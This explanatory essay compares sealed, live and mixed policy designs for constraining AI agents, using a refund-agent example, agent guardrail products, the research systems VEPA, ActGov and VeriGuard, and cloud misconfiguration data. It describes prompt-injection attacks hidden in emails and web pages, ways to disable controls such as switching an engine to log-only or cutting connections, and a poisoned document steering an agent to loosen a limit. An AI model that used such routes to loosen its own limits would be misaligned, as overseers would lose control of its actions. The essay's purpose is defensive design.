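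The analysis would report the same if somebody raised the refund limit from $100 to $1,000. The report would draw a reviewer's attention to the change, but the analysis can't distinguish a justified increase from a mistake any better than the engine can. AWS also runs some checks automatically, such as one for rules that permit everything, and rejects changes that fail them. Operators can turn this off, and one of AWS's own sample commands includes an option to ignore all findings. Because these checks don't require a redeployment, they weaken the claim that only a new release can give a policy a proper review. A team with a sealed policy could run them too.

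Companies that use several agent frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI, have another reason to centralize their policies. Each framework has its own way of adding checks. Microsoft points out that a company has to rewrite the same policy for each one, and its security team has no single place to write or audit the rules. In Microsoft's demonstration, a policy bars an email agent from writing to people outside the company. A Python program and a Node program load the same policy file, submit the same request and receive the same denial.

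This works only if the two programs describe the situation the same way. If the Python program labels a document "confidential" and the Node program doesn't, the same rule can lead to different decisions. With shared rules, a company can write its policy once, but it still has to test each agent's snapshots.

### A single point of failure and a single target

If every agent depends on one policy service, a fault in that service can affect them all. The shop must decide in advance what its agents do when the service doesn't respond. If they fail open and allow everything, anyone who can disable the service can remove every limit. Failing closed blocks everything, which protects the money but stops every refund. NHIMG, a site about the security of machine accounts, warns companies against allowing actions during an outage just to keep automation running.

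AgentCore fails closed in the cases that AWS documents. According to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*, a gateway that lacks permission to consult the engine denies every tool call, even if the rules would allow it. *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine to an existing* (Jinno, 2025) describes how a developer ran into this during the preview. Attaching an engine to an older gateway didn't update the gateway's permissions, and the gateway returned an error instead of its list of tools.

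A company can also encrypt its rules with its own key. AWS's *Encrypt your AgentCore policy engine with a customer-managed KMS key* warns that if the engine loses access to the key, it denies all requests. Nobody can restore a deleted key or give the engine a different one, so the company would have to create a new engine. AWS advises companies to restrict who can delete keys and to set up break-glass access, an emergency route for trusted staff, in case the policy service becomes inaccessible.

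Microsoft's specification also fails closed. If the software that evaluates a rule has an error, it returns "deny". If a rule requires a person's approval and no approval system is available, the harness must block the action. Strands Agents doesn't cover what happens if an agent loses contact with the Agent Control server. In its sample rule, the server runs the check, so the shop should disconnect a test agent to see whether it keeps running.

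The best answer to the objection is to distribute the rules centrally but evaluate them next to each agent. In the setup Microsoft recommends for large fleets, a management service sends out the rules and the toolkit applies them beside the agent, so an agent with a local copy can keep working if the service fails. DefenseClaw also protects against faulty updates. It compiles the new rules before replacing the old ones, and if they contain an error, it keeps using the last good version, which engineers call "failing stale".

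But a stale policy can be dangerous. If a supervisor tries to lower the $1,000 limit and makes a typo in the rule, DefenseClaw reports the error and the agents keep paying refunds of up to $1,000. An agent that has lost its connection doesn't receive the correction, and an attacker could cut the connection to block it. The shop can limit the risk by giving each copy of the policy an expiry time. For example, if an agent hasn't confirmed its rules for ten minutes, it could stop making refunds but keep answering questions about orders. A bad rule that passes every check still spreads to all the agents, and central policy data have caused large outages this way.

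A central service is also an attractive target, since one successful intrusion could loosen the limits on every agent. In AgentCore, an intruder with permission to update a gateway could switch its whole policy engine to log-only mode without editing any rules. No rule could then block a tool call through that gateway until somebody switched the engine back.

AWS recommends separate roles for running the gateway and managing its policies, so that a compromised gateway can't be used to change its own policies. The sealed design has central targets too, because an intruder who controls the shop's repository and signing key can release a bad policy to every agent. That release would normally have to go through a build, tests and a staged rollout, during which someone at the shop might notice the change. A live service could give its operators the same chance to notice a bad change by delaying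 any change that loosens a limit and applying stricter limits at once.

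## The case for a fixed core with an adjustable layer

A rule that delays loosening a limit, but not tightening it, still doesn't determine how far the limit can be loosened. Advocates of a mixed design would fix a few outer limits and let operators change everything within them while the agent runs. For example, the shop could let a supervisor set the refund limit anywhere up to $500 and require a new release for anything higher.

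NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes a version of this view. When one agent starts another, the new agent gets a ceiling on its authority. Warning signs such as anomaly scores can reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. NVIDIA's introduction to OpenShell adds that an agent that runs into a limit can propose a policy change, but a person has final approval.

Part of the case for this design is that it saves reviewers' time. Most policy changes are small and some are urgent, so a full release for each one would take too much time. The limits that protect against losses the shop couldn't absorb are few enough for people to read and test line by line.

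### The intersection rule

Let C be the set of actions that the core allows and L the set that the adjustable layer allows. The agent may take an action only if it belongs to both sets:

allowed actions = C ∩ L

The agent can take only the actions in C ∩ L, which is a subset of C whatever L contains. A careless supervisor or an intruder who edits L can therefore restore an action that the old L denied, but can't permit one outside C. The supervisor can still stop every refund at once by emptying L.

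An "action" here includes its arguments and the relevant facts, so one action might be a $60 refund on an order that cost $60. Suppose the shop's core has two rules: no refund above $500, and no refund above what the customer paid. Somebody then raises the adjustable limit from $100 to $1,000 by mistake.

| Request | Core | Result with a $100 limit | Result with a $1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
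| $60 for a $60 kettle | allow | paid | paid |
| $300 for a $300 vacuum cleaner | allow | denied | paid |
| $900 for a $60 kettle | deny | denied | denied |
| $800 for a recalled $800 oven | deny | denied | denied |

The price rule limits the loss here more than the $500 cap does. Fifty fraudulent claims for $60 kettles could cost the shop $25,000 with the cap alone, half of what the mistaken limit would otherwise allow, but at most $3,000 with the price rule.

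The drawback of the fixed core is that the supervisor can't raise the limit far enough for the oven recall. The shop could set the cap at $1,000 to prepare for recalls, but then the cap wouldn't block the mistaken limit.

A system can apply the rule by checking every action against both sets, or by checking each new L before loading it and rejecting any L that isn't a subset of C. The check on every action still works if a bad L gets loaded. With the check at loading, the supervisor finds out immediately that $1,000 is too high, whereas the check on every action would enforce $500 without notifying anyone. A shop can use both. In Cedar, a few sealed forbid rules could serve as the core, because they override every permit rule.

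The intersection rule has gaps if C describes single actions. Fifty separate $100 refunds to one customer can each satisfy the core. To stop them, the core needs the customer's running total, stored where the agent can't edit it. The rule also doesn't stop an operator from turning off the logs, because doing so adds nothing to L, so the shop has to lock that setting separately.

### Caps in cloud accounts and coding agents

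Cloud companies have used the intersection rule for years. A large company may have hundreds of AWS accounts, each with its own administrators. AWS lets the company attach "service control policies" to these accounts. A policy sets the maximum permissions without granting any, so a user can do something only if both the policy and the account's own permissions allow it. If the company's policy forbids deleting audit logs, an account administrator with every other permission still can't delete them. AWS exempts the management account, from which the company runs all the others, so the policies don't restrain an intruder there.

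Claude Code has a similar arrangement for companies. Administrators can install managed settings, which take priority over the settings of individual users and projects. A user can add deny rules but can't cancel the company's.

Neither cap is immutable at runtime. The central team can edit a service control policy while programs are running, so the core is fixed only for the people below that team. These cores have the same strengths and weaknesses as any policy that a central team can change at runtime.

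A core also has to limit which exceptions people or programs can approve. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this doesn't add to the folders the agent may write to or turn on network access. However, the reviewer can approve edits outside those folders and connections that the sandbox has blocked, and approved actions go ahead. The sandbox settings are a default that a single approval can override. Similarly, if a member of the shop's staff can approve the $800 oven refund inside the agent, the $500 limit applies only to refunds the agent makes alone, and the core needs a higher limit for approved refunds.

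### What OpenShell locks and what it reloads

OpenShell's locked file and process limits come closer to a core that nobody can edit in the running system. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* labels each section of the policy file "static" or "dynamic":

| Section | What it controls | When an operator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| filesystem_policy | folders the agent can read or write | only by re-creating the sandbox |
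| landlock | how strictly the Linux kernel must enforce the file rules | only by re-creating the sandbox |
| process | the user account the agent runs under | only by re-creating the sandbox |
| network_policies | which programs can reach which addresses, and with what requests | while the sandbox runs |
| network_middlewares | extra processing of traffic to chosen addresses | while the sandbox runs |

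This division depends more on how the rules are enforced than on how much danger they prevent. Linux doesn't let a process lift Landlock restrictions once they apply to it, whereas network traffic passes through a proxy that can load new rules at any time. For a programming agent, the file rules may matter most. The refund agent would do its damage through the payment service, which it reaches over the network, so its most important OpenShell rules are in the part that operators can edit while the agent is running. That part also includes the setting for whether violations are blocked or only logged.

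The locked part can also fail to take effect. If the computer's kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell by default logs a warning and starts the sandbox without it. The file rules are still immutable, but the kernel doesn't enforce them. An operator who relies on these rules should choose the "hard_requirement" mode, which prevents the sandbox from starting without Landlock.

A live policy change doesn't take effect everywhere at once. According to NVIDIA, a reloaded policy applies to the next connection or the next web request that the proxy can read, but it doesn't interrupt a raw stream that is already open, such as a WebSocket connection. A supervisor who blocks the payment service would therefore have to make sure that no such stream to it was still open.

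OpenShell also has an optional feature, described in NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, that lets agents request additional permissions. After a blocked request, the agent can submit a draft rule, such as one allowing it to update a single documentation folder on GitHub. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it, and an approved rule takes effect without a restart. The guide tells developers to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's reasons only as context.

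In May 2026, the OpenShell developer zredlined (2026) submitted a change that would approve some policy edits without human review. A program called a prover compares the policy before and after a proposed edit. If it finds no new risk of the kinds it checks for, it approves the edit in about a second. Otherwise, the edit waits for a human reviewer, with the prover's evidence attached. An agent could then widen the adjustable layer many times a day without anyone looking, which makes a firm core more important.

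OpenShell's global policy replaces the rules of every sandbox in full, and while it is in force, OpenShell rejects changes to individual sandboxes. A company can therefore fix the network rules for everybody or leave them to each team, but it can't set a maximum and let the teams adjust below it. A draft that zredlined posted in June would add this option. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, would try to prove that a new policy allows nothing outside a maximum approved by the security team. This is the check that L is a subset of C. The draft would also score how much reach a change adds, so that narrow grants could pass while broad ones went to review. zredlined described the draft as not ready to merge.

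### Policies that change with experience

Researchers have gone further by letting a model write the policy and using ordinary software to check it. If this works, the adjustable layer could improve as the agent meets new cases. Three systems show how much such a check can do. They differ in when the check runs and what requirements the policy must meet.

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, update the policy during deployment. A small model first turns each agent action into a record with eight fields, including the recipient, the kind of data and the authorization. Each rule allows or refuses some combination of values, such as refusing to send confidential data outside the company. After a batch of decisions, the system receives feedback on some of them. It then improves the policy as follows:

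1. A larger model proposes a patch that adds, deletes, rewrites, splits or merges rules.
2. A verifier rejects the patch if a rule is malformed, or if an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule could both match the same record.
3. The system scores each surviving policy on how many past mistakes it repairs and how many correct decisions it preserves. It keeps every policy that no other beats on both counts, and builds the next patch on one of these.
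4. After at most 30 attempts, it selects the policy whose weaker score is highest.

A new rule still has no effect until enough evidence supports it. Let s be the number of past cases that agree with the rule and c the number that contradict it. Starting from the assumption that every error rate is equally likely, the system estimates the rule's error rate q as

q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

and activates the rule when the median of this distribution is at most 5 percent. If c is zero, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1)), so the rule needs 13 supporting cases. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32, and later contradictions can deactivate the rule.

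This is a low bar for a rule that allows payments. A median of 5 percent means the true error rate is as likely to be above 5 percent as below it. By the same formula, a shop that wanted to be 95 percent sure the error rate was below 5 percent would need 58 supporting cases and no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, because the cases that inspired a rule also count as evidence for it.

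The researchers tested VEPA on three benchmarks with 3,293 recorded agent interactions and gave feedback on half of them. They compared it with a model that had no memory, two systems that keep safety notes in ordinary language (AGrail and LiSA), and two conventional rule-learning methods. They scored each system by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a system allows unsafe actions and when it refuses safe ones. On a mixture of the three benchmarks, VEPA finished at 0.86, LiSA at 0.80 and AGrail at 0.78. When the researchers reversed a tenth of the feedback, VEPA scored 0.81 and the better of LiSA and AGrail scored 0.77.

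These scores cover only the actions that VEPA's rules decided, which by the end were 80 to 89 percent of each benchmark. In a separate test that counted undecided actions as errors, removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. So even a purely formal check on a model's edits is worth having. But an F1 of 0.86 leaves many wrong decisions, and VEPA's updates turned 3.8 percent of previously correct decisions into mistakes, while LiSA's turned 8.5 percent.

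VEPA has no fixed limit on what the policy may allow. A patch can delete a refusal or add a permission, and the verifier accepts it as long as the rules are well formed and don't conflict. The shop could add a fixed core by preventing patches from editing certain "refuse" rules and feedback from deactivating them. The existing conflict check would then reject any "allow" rule that overlapped them. The researchers didn't test this, though it looks like a small change. Rule fields take values from fixed lists, so the shop's software would have to supply a value such as "above the price paid" instead of a dollar amount.

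Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, check the policy against stated invariants, conditions that must always hold, before the agent starts work. A model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of normal tasks and records of attacks. A solver called Z3 then looks for a counterexample to each invariant:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Invariant(r, v)

The solver searches for a situation r in which the policy gives a verdict v that the invariant forbids. Suppose a draft rule lets loyal customers have any refund under $500, and the invariant is "no refund above the price paid". The solver would produce a counterexample, such as a $400 refund on a $60 kettle. The model then revises the rule. When no counterexample remains for any invariant, administrators review the policy, and the system freezes it.

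At runtime, ActGov allows an action only if it falls within the permissions for the current task and breaks no other rule, which is the intersection rule again. Each update needs a new frozen policy, so ActGov as a whole is closer to the sealed design than to VEPA.

The tests used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material that the agent reads. Half of the attack cases were used to build the policy, with ten rounds of revision and human review, and the other half to test it. On AgentDyn, the harder benchmark, attacks on four undefended models succeeded 3.6 to 11.1 percent of the time. With ActGov, the rate was at most 0.7 percent on AgentDyn and zero on AgentDojo.

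The agents also completed less of their ordinary work when they ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro. The share of AgentDyn tasks they completed when there was no attack fell from 76.7 to 60.0 percent, though with Qwen3.6-flash it stayed at 66.7 percent. Agents still completed far more AgentDyn tasks with ActGov than with any of the four other defenses tested. They completed at most 21.7 percent with Progent, which restricts tool calls by privilege, at most 30.0 percent with DRIFT, which validates actions as the agent works, and none with CaMeL or ACE, which impose stricter structures on the agent. ActGov's advantage was less clear on AgentDojo. With DeepSeek, agents completed 81.6 percent of the tasks under Progent, which let through 0.8 percent of the attacks, and 75.5 percent under ActGov, which let through none.

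*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), the third system, turns a request in ordinary language into a Python function that allows or denies actions. A model writes the function and the formal constraints it must satisfy. The system prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous, generates tests and revises the function until it passes them. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove that the function's result satisfies the constraints whenever the stated preconditions hold. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

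Agent Security Bench tests attacks on ten agents in settings such as finance and online shopping. Attacks on an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 51.9 percent of the time on average, and older defenses, such as paraphrasing the user's request, still let most attacks through. VeriGuard reduced the success rate to zero, as did a much simpler guardrail in which a model read the same request and judged each action directly. But the agent completed 63.3 percent of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2 percent with the guardrail.

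The proof probably explains little of that difference. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The agent completed 38.1 percent of its tasks when VeriGuard only blocked the offending action, and 63.3 percent when VeriGuard stopped the tool call, told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan. Sending the message without stopping the call let 11.9 percent of attacks succeed. For the shop, this suggests that the engine should return a reason with each denied refund but never rely on the model to act on it.

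### What a verifier can and cannot check

A verifier checks one formal object against another, so its result is only as reliable as the translation of what people meant into formal terms. Suppose the shop asks for a rule limiting refunds to what the customer paid, and the model writes the constraint as "refund ≤ order price". A customer who uses a $40 voucher on a $60 kettle pays $20 but could be refunded $60, which would lose the shop $40. The verifier can still correctly prove that the function never refunds more than the order price.

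VeriGuard's questions to the user might catch this mistake, but if nobody is available to answer, the system picks the interpretation that seems most plausible. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the proof is sound only if the user checks that the constraints match the intention. Reading a few constraints is easier than reading a whole program, but the user still has to know about vouchers.

All three systems also use a model at runtime to translate some of the agent's messages into facts that the rules can test. If a customer writes "your manager has already approved this" and the model records the refund as authorized, even a fully verified rule will allow it. ActGov reduces this danger by computing many of its facts directly from the tool call and the session's history. A core should use only facts computed this way or taken from the shop's own records.

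ActGov's tests also assume that the user is honest and that attacks arrive only through other material. This suits a personal assistant, but the refund agent's user is a customer who may be committing the fraud, so the shop can't treat the request itself as authorization.

### Choosing the core

People have to decide what the core contains, and no solver can detect that a necessary rule is missing. ActGov's results suggest that few limits are general enough to suit every agent. It describes its "hard invariants" as global security properties, yet only seven of the fifteen apply in both benchmarks. Others concern particular services, such as a ban on Slack messages with links unrelated to the task.

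Zhang and colleagues also tried each policy on the benchmark it wasn't built for. No attack succeeded in either direction, but the agent could hardly work. On AgentDyn, it completed 10.0 percent of the unattacked tasks with AgentDojo's policy, compared with 60.0 percent with AgentDyn's own. This suggests that a vendor can't write one detailed core for all its customers, though other shared cores might be less restrictive, because the researchers swapped whole policies, including task permissions that would naturally differ. The shop has to write much of its own core, and NVIDIA concedes that even a policy enforced outside the agent "can still be wrong".

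None of these tests compares a mixed design with a fully sealed or fully live one. VEPA changes its rules during deployment but has no sealed core, while ActGov and VeriGuard check the policy before the agent starts. The case for combining a sealed core with live rules rests on the intersection rule, which guarantees that a bad edit can't take the agent outside C but doesn't establish how much harm the agent can do inside it.

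The shop can reduce that harm by basing the core on the loss it could survive. If the core only caps each refund at $500, one bad refund a minute at that cap would cost the shop $150,000 in five hours. If the core also stops automatic refunds after $5,000 in a day and sends the rest to staff, the daily loss can't exceed $5,000, whatever anyone does to the adjustable limit. A fraudster could use up the daily total by noon and leave honest customers waiting for staff, so the shop would want an alarm well before refunds reached $5,000. It would also have to decide who may approve a higher total before a busy season or a recall.

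## What cloud misconfiguration data say about how settings go wrong

A daily total limits the damage a bad setting can do, but the shop still doesn't know where bad settings come from. Sealing the policy would prevent much more harm if most bad settings come from changes made after release than if most are wrong from the start. Agents are too new to have a long record of failures, so the closest evidence comes from cloud computing, where companies have been misconfiguring permissions, firewalls and storage for well over a decade.

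### Four causes of a harmful setting

The shop's refund limit could become harmful in four ways:

| Cause | Example | Would sealing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at release | A developer types 1000 instead of 100, and the reviewer misses it | No, the mistake stays until the next release |
| Changed later by authorized staff | A supervisor raises the limit for one customer and forgets to lower it | Yes, unless a reviewer would have approved the same change |
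| Changed without authority | An intruder raises the limit with a supervisor's password | Yes, unless the intruder can also release a new version |
| Correct once but outdated | Fraudsters learn that the shop pays any claim under $100 without checking | No, and a new limit takes longer to arrive |

A mistake introduced in a new reviewed version belongs in the first row, even if every earlier version was right, because the sealed design would have deployed that version.

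A live service can require the same review as a sealed one, so the added benefit of sealing is protection against edits that bypass that review.

To estimate the value of that protection, the shop would want to know what share of harmful settings falls in each row. No large public dataset appears to sort cases this way, but security companies count how often misconfigurations let intruders in, and researchers have collected and studied individual mistakes.

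### How intruders got into Google Cloud

Twice a year, Google publishes figures on how intruders first got into its cloud customers' systems during the previous half-year. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) found that intruders used a misconfiguration in 29.4 percent of incidents in the first half of 2025. In the second half, that share fell to 21 percent, while flaws in software that customers had installed rose to 44.5 percent and became the most common way in, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026).

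Cybersecurity Dive (2024) and Security Boulevard's *Google Issues Cloud Security Wake-Up Call as Threats Evolve* (2025) give Google's earlier figures:

| Period | Misconfiguration | Weak or missing credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 17% | 51% |
| First half of 2024 | 30% | 47% |
| Second half of 2024 | 34% | 46% |
| First half of 2025 | 29.4% | 47.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 21.0% | 27.2% |

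The share of misconfigurations doubled in a year and then fell by more than a third, but it was still higher at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2023.

The share can fall even if the number of cases stays the same. Suppose intruders used a misconfiguration in 30 incidents in each half of 2025. Thirty is 29.4 percent of 102 incidents and 21 percent of 143. An extra 41 break-ins by other routes would produce the whole decline, even if no company had improved its configuration. The jump in software flaws makes this a real possibility.

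Google publishes percentages but not the number of incidents. The smallest total that fits every figure for the first half of 2025 is 34 incidents, 10 of them involving a misconfiguration. For the second half, it is 81 incidents, 17 of them involving one. Larger totals also fit. If the smallest totals are right, misconfiguration cases rose by 70 percent while their share of incidents fell. With so few incidents, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two shares about one time in three. Google warns that its figures come from a subset of the activity it observed and may not represent all customers.

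Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024) quotes Google as attributing the jump to 30 percent in early 2024 largely to a "high volume of detections" of poorly configured environments. Better detection could raise the figure without any change in how often companies make mistakes.

Another part of Google's 2026 report shows how much the figures depend on the sample. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated break-ins at companies using any of the major clouds or online business software. In the second half of 2025, stolen or misused identities accounted for 83 percent of those cases, misconfigurations for 7 percent and software flaws for 2 percent. Many of Mandiant's cases involved deliberate data theft, with callers who tricked help desks into resetting passwords, whereas Google's cloud figures include attacks by opportunists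 who break in to mine cryptocurrency. A company can't estimate its own risk from misconfiguration by simply picking one of the two figures.

Google also counts each incident under a single cause. It writes that intruders have been targeting both unpatched applications and firewall rules that let in too much traffic. If an intruder uses a software flaw on a server that the firewall should have hidden, Google probably counts the case as a software flaw, although a correct firewall setting would have stopped it.

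Google says secure defaults and automated guardrails may have caused the decline by closing the easier routes. Google's Chuvakin (2025), in *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!*, had been more skeptical about the previous year's figures, suggesting that secure defaults perhaps help new deployments but do nothing for systems already running. If so, many dangerous settings are old ones that nobody has touched, and sealing them wouldn't have made them safer.

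### Software that becomes dangerous without changing

The rise in software flaws is relevant to the fourth cause in the table, because a program can pass every test and become dangerous later even if nobody edits it. In December 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw called React2Shell in a popular tool for building websites. Within about 48 hours of the disclosure, Google Cloud saw intruders using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners on customers' servers.

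Google compares the 44.5 percent with 2.9 percent in the first half of 2025, which slightly overstates the increase. The 44.5 percent combines two similar categories, but the 2025 report listed "remote code execution" and "software issue" separately, at 2.9 percent each. The fair comparison is probably with about 6 percent, which still makes the increase more than sevenfold.

Google recommends installing a full patch within 72 hours. A team with sealed servers could easily meet that target if it replaced them as quickly as Stitch Fix replaced its servers, but not if it rarely rebuilt them.

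Most companies are much slower than either method allows. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Wrong settings can last even longer. Among companies that supply services to others, half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions found in cloud accounts were still there after almost eight months.

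For an agent's policy, delays of that length would matter far more than whether a change takes ten seconds or twenty minutes to arrive.

### Verizon's breaches, an expert ranking and a forecast

Verizon's annual report covers far more cases than Google's. The 2026 edition analyzes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. The category closest to misconfiguration is "Miscellaneous Errors", which accounted for 25 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12 percent in the 2025 edition and 8 percent in the 2026 edition.

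That category includes much more than settings. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the most common errors in Verizon's healthcare data were sending data to the wrong person, losing devices or files, and misconfigurations such as exposing a database to the internet. An employee can email a patient's records to a stranger even when every server policy is correct.

In Verizon's latest figures, the share of breaches involving error fell by a third, but their number grew by roughly a fifth. They made up 12 percent of the 12,195 breaches in the 2025 edition, or about 1,460, and 8 percent of the 22,000 in the latest edition, or about 1,760. This shows that the arithmetic in the 30-case example can happen in practice. It doesn't prove that employees made more mistakes, because Verizon's contributors and their methods can change from year to year.

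The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranks threats by asking experts. Misconfiguration and inadequate change control ranked first in 2024 and fifth in August 2026, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026). In the 2026 ranking, inadequate control of identities and access came first, and attacks that use AI entered the list in second.

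The ranking measures what more than 500 experts worry about, so misconfiguration can fall in rank just because they now worry more about something else. The categories also overlap. If the shop let its agent read every customer's record, an expert could call this a misconfiguration or poor access control. The shop also needs to distinguish between settings that were wrong from the start and those that somebody changed badly, but the Alliance puts misconfiguration and change control in one category.

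In *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019), the research company Gartner predicted that 99 percent of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. It had earlier predicted 95 percent through 2020. Articles about cloud security often state the 99 percent forecast as fact.

Gartner's forecast may have been close. Google says the software attacks it saw in late 2025 didn't breach its core infrastructure, so the attackers got in on the customers' side. But "the customer's fault" covers all four causes in the table, including weak passwords and unpatched software as well as bad settings. Even if Gartner's number were exactly right, the shop couldn't use it to decide whether to seal its policy.

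### Studies of individual mistakes

Breach figures rarely include details of the setting involved, so researchers have also collected individual cases of misconfiguration. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorted 772 real misconfiguration issues by root cause. Some settings had invalid values. Others relied on an unavailable resource or didn't work with another component. In the remaining cases, people misunderstood what a setting would do.

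Each of these could happen to the shop. A developer might write "one hundred" where the policy engine expects a number, or point the engine to a rule file that doesn't exist. The AgentCore gateway that lacked permission to access its new policy engine is an example of two components that weren't configured to work together. And an operator might leave OpenShell in "audit" mode, believing that this mode blocks forbidden requests.

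The last mistake, misunderstanding a setting, is the most worrying for a safety policy. An invalid value or a missing file tends to cause an error that somebody notices, often during testing, but a misunderstood setting is valid and the software runs normally with it. A reviewer who shares the misunderstanding will approve it, and a test would catch it only if somebody thought to send a forbidden request and check that it failed.

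*Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) sorted 719 defects in Kubernetes configuration files from 185 open-source repositories into 15 categories. Eight existing checking tools could together detect defects in only eight of the categories. The researchers wrote their own checker for two serious categories that the tools missed. It found 26 previously unknown defects that developers confirmed, and the developers had fixed 19 of them by publication.

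All 719 defects were in versioned files, where advocates of sealing want policies kept. A sealed deployment would have copied the defects to every server. This is good evidence that version control doesn't keep mistakes out, and that teams should run automated checks before release whichever design they use.

The researchers searched repositories, which may have no record of changes that engineers make directly to a running system in an emergency. Their findings therefore aren't evidence that most harmful settings are wrong at release. A study of emergency edits would have the opposite bias. To learn whether harmful settings are more often wrong at release or made wrong later, researchers would have to start from a set of harmful incidents and trace each setting back to when it became wrong.

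Facebook came closer to this. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), by Tang, Kooburat and colleagues, reviewed the company's high-impact incidents over three months and found that configuration was involved in 16 percent. Software bugs caused most of the rest. Writers often cite the 16 percent as the share of incidents that configuration causes. The incidents were service failures, such as outages, not break-ins.

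The researchers attributed 42 percent of the incidents in this 16 percent to obvious errors, such as typing mistakes, and 36 percent to subtler errors that were hard to foresee. In the other 22 percent, the new setting was valid but exposed a bug in the program that used it.

Facebook's engineers were allowed to make these changes, and the company had code review and automated tests for configuration. Many of the errors on live systems had therefore probably passed the kind of review that a sealed policy relies on. Sealing would have delayed these errors without necessarily preventing them. The figures come from one unusually large company more than a decade ago, so they are weak evidence of how often the shop would have the same problem.

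### The Capital One breach

The well-documented breach of the bank Capital One shows how hard it can be to assign a single cause. In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data that the bank stored on AWS. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

The criminal complaint and later technical analyses describe how it worked:

1. Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program that filters incoming internet traffic, on a server at AWS. Because of a misconfiguration, an outsider could make it pass a request to an internal AWS address.
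2. That address supplies AWS servers with temporary credentials. It returned the credentials that belonged to the firewall.
3. With these, Thompson could list more than 700 of the bank's storage folders and copy files from them.

The misconfigured firewall is the best-known error, but the public record doesn't show when it was misconfigured. Sealing the setting might have prevented the breach if an engineer loosened it on a running server, but would have preserved the mistake if the firewall went into service that way.

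The firewall's permissions were a separate problem. A program that filters web traffic has no obvious need to read credit card applications. In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, fined Capital One $80 million, faulting the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and its internal auditors for missing many weaknesses. This suggests at least some of the settings were wrong from the start.

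The design of the internal AWS address was arguably outdated, too. Any program on the server could get credentials from it by sending a simple request. In November 2019, AWS introduced a safer version that requires a session token, which makes this kind of attack much harder. The older design had been normal for years, though security researchers had warned about it before the breach.

Only an unauthorized change clearly doesn't fit, because the firewall's existing permissions were enough for Thompson and she didn't have to loosen any. Statistics on how intruders get in generally don't cover the settings they change afterward. If an intruder used a stolen password to break in and then raised a refund limit, the breach would be counted under the stolen password, not the changed limit. Google's and Verizon's figures therefore can't be used to measure how much protection sealing gives against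 intruders.

A fixed core would have been more likely than a seal to limit the damage. If a rule outside the firewall team's control had barred the firewall from customer data, the stolen credentials would have been much less useful to the attacker, no matter when the firewall was misconfigured. Google Cloud now recommends a similar company-wide rule that prevents anyone from opening a firewall to the whole internet.

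Faster policy changes would have made little difference. Thompson copied the data in March, and Capital One did not learn of it until an outsider emailed the bank almost four months later, in July. The bank then fixed the configuration quickly.

### How far the cloud record applies to agents

The evidence on excessive permissions applies most directly to agents, which often reach other systems through service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people). Security Boulevard reports that 46 percent of the security alerts Google observed in the second half of 2024 involved a service account with more permissions than it needed. An alert isn't a breach, but a company that gives its payroll program too much access will probably do the same with its agent.

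An agent may also be easier to misuse than a firewall. Capital One's firewall used its own permissions to act on an outsider's request, and the shop's agent routinely does the same for customers. Thompson needed technical skill to make the firewall send the right request, while a customer only has to write the agent a persuasive message.

The figures on how intruders get in apply less well to agent policies, because much of the harm a bad policy can do involves no break-in. If the shop sets its limit at $1,000 by mistake, a dishonest customer can collect $900 for a kettle without breaking into anything, and Google's data wouldn't include the case.

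Agent settings may also become outdated faster than cloud settings. A private storage folder stays private if nobody edits it, but the effect of a refund limit depends on which refunds the model requests, and that can change when the vendor updates the model or customers find a new way to mislead it. A limit that was adequate for a cautious model might be too loose for a less cautious successor. No published figures show how often this happens, but it is a reason to expect more cases of the fourth cause, where sealing doesn't help.

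On the other hand, agents have begun to change settings, and the more settings they can edit, the more useful a seal becomes. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes companies that let agents adjust the configuration of live systems, and warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent against its owner. Suppose the shop has a second agent that maintains its servers, and a malicious document causes it to raise the refund limit. The agent had permission to edit the file, but nobody at the shop decided to raise the limit. A seal would block the change, as long as the maintenance agent can't also release new versions.

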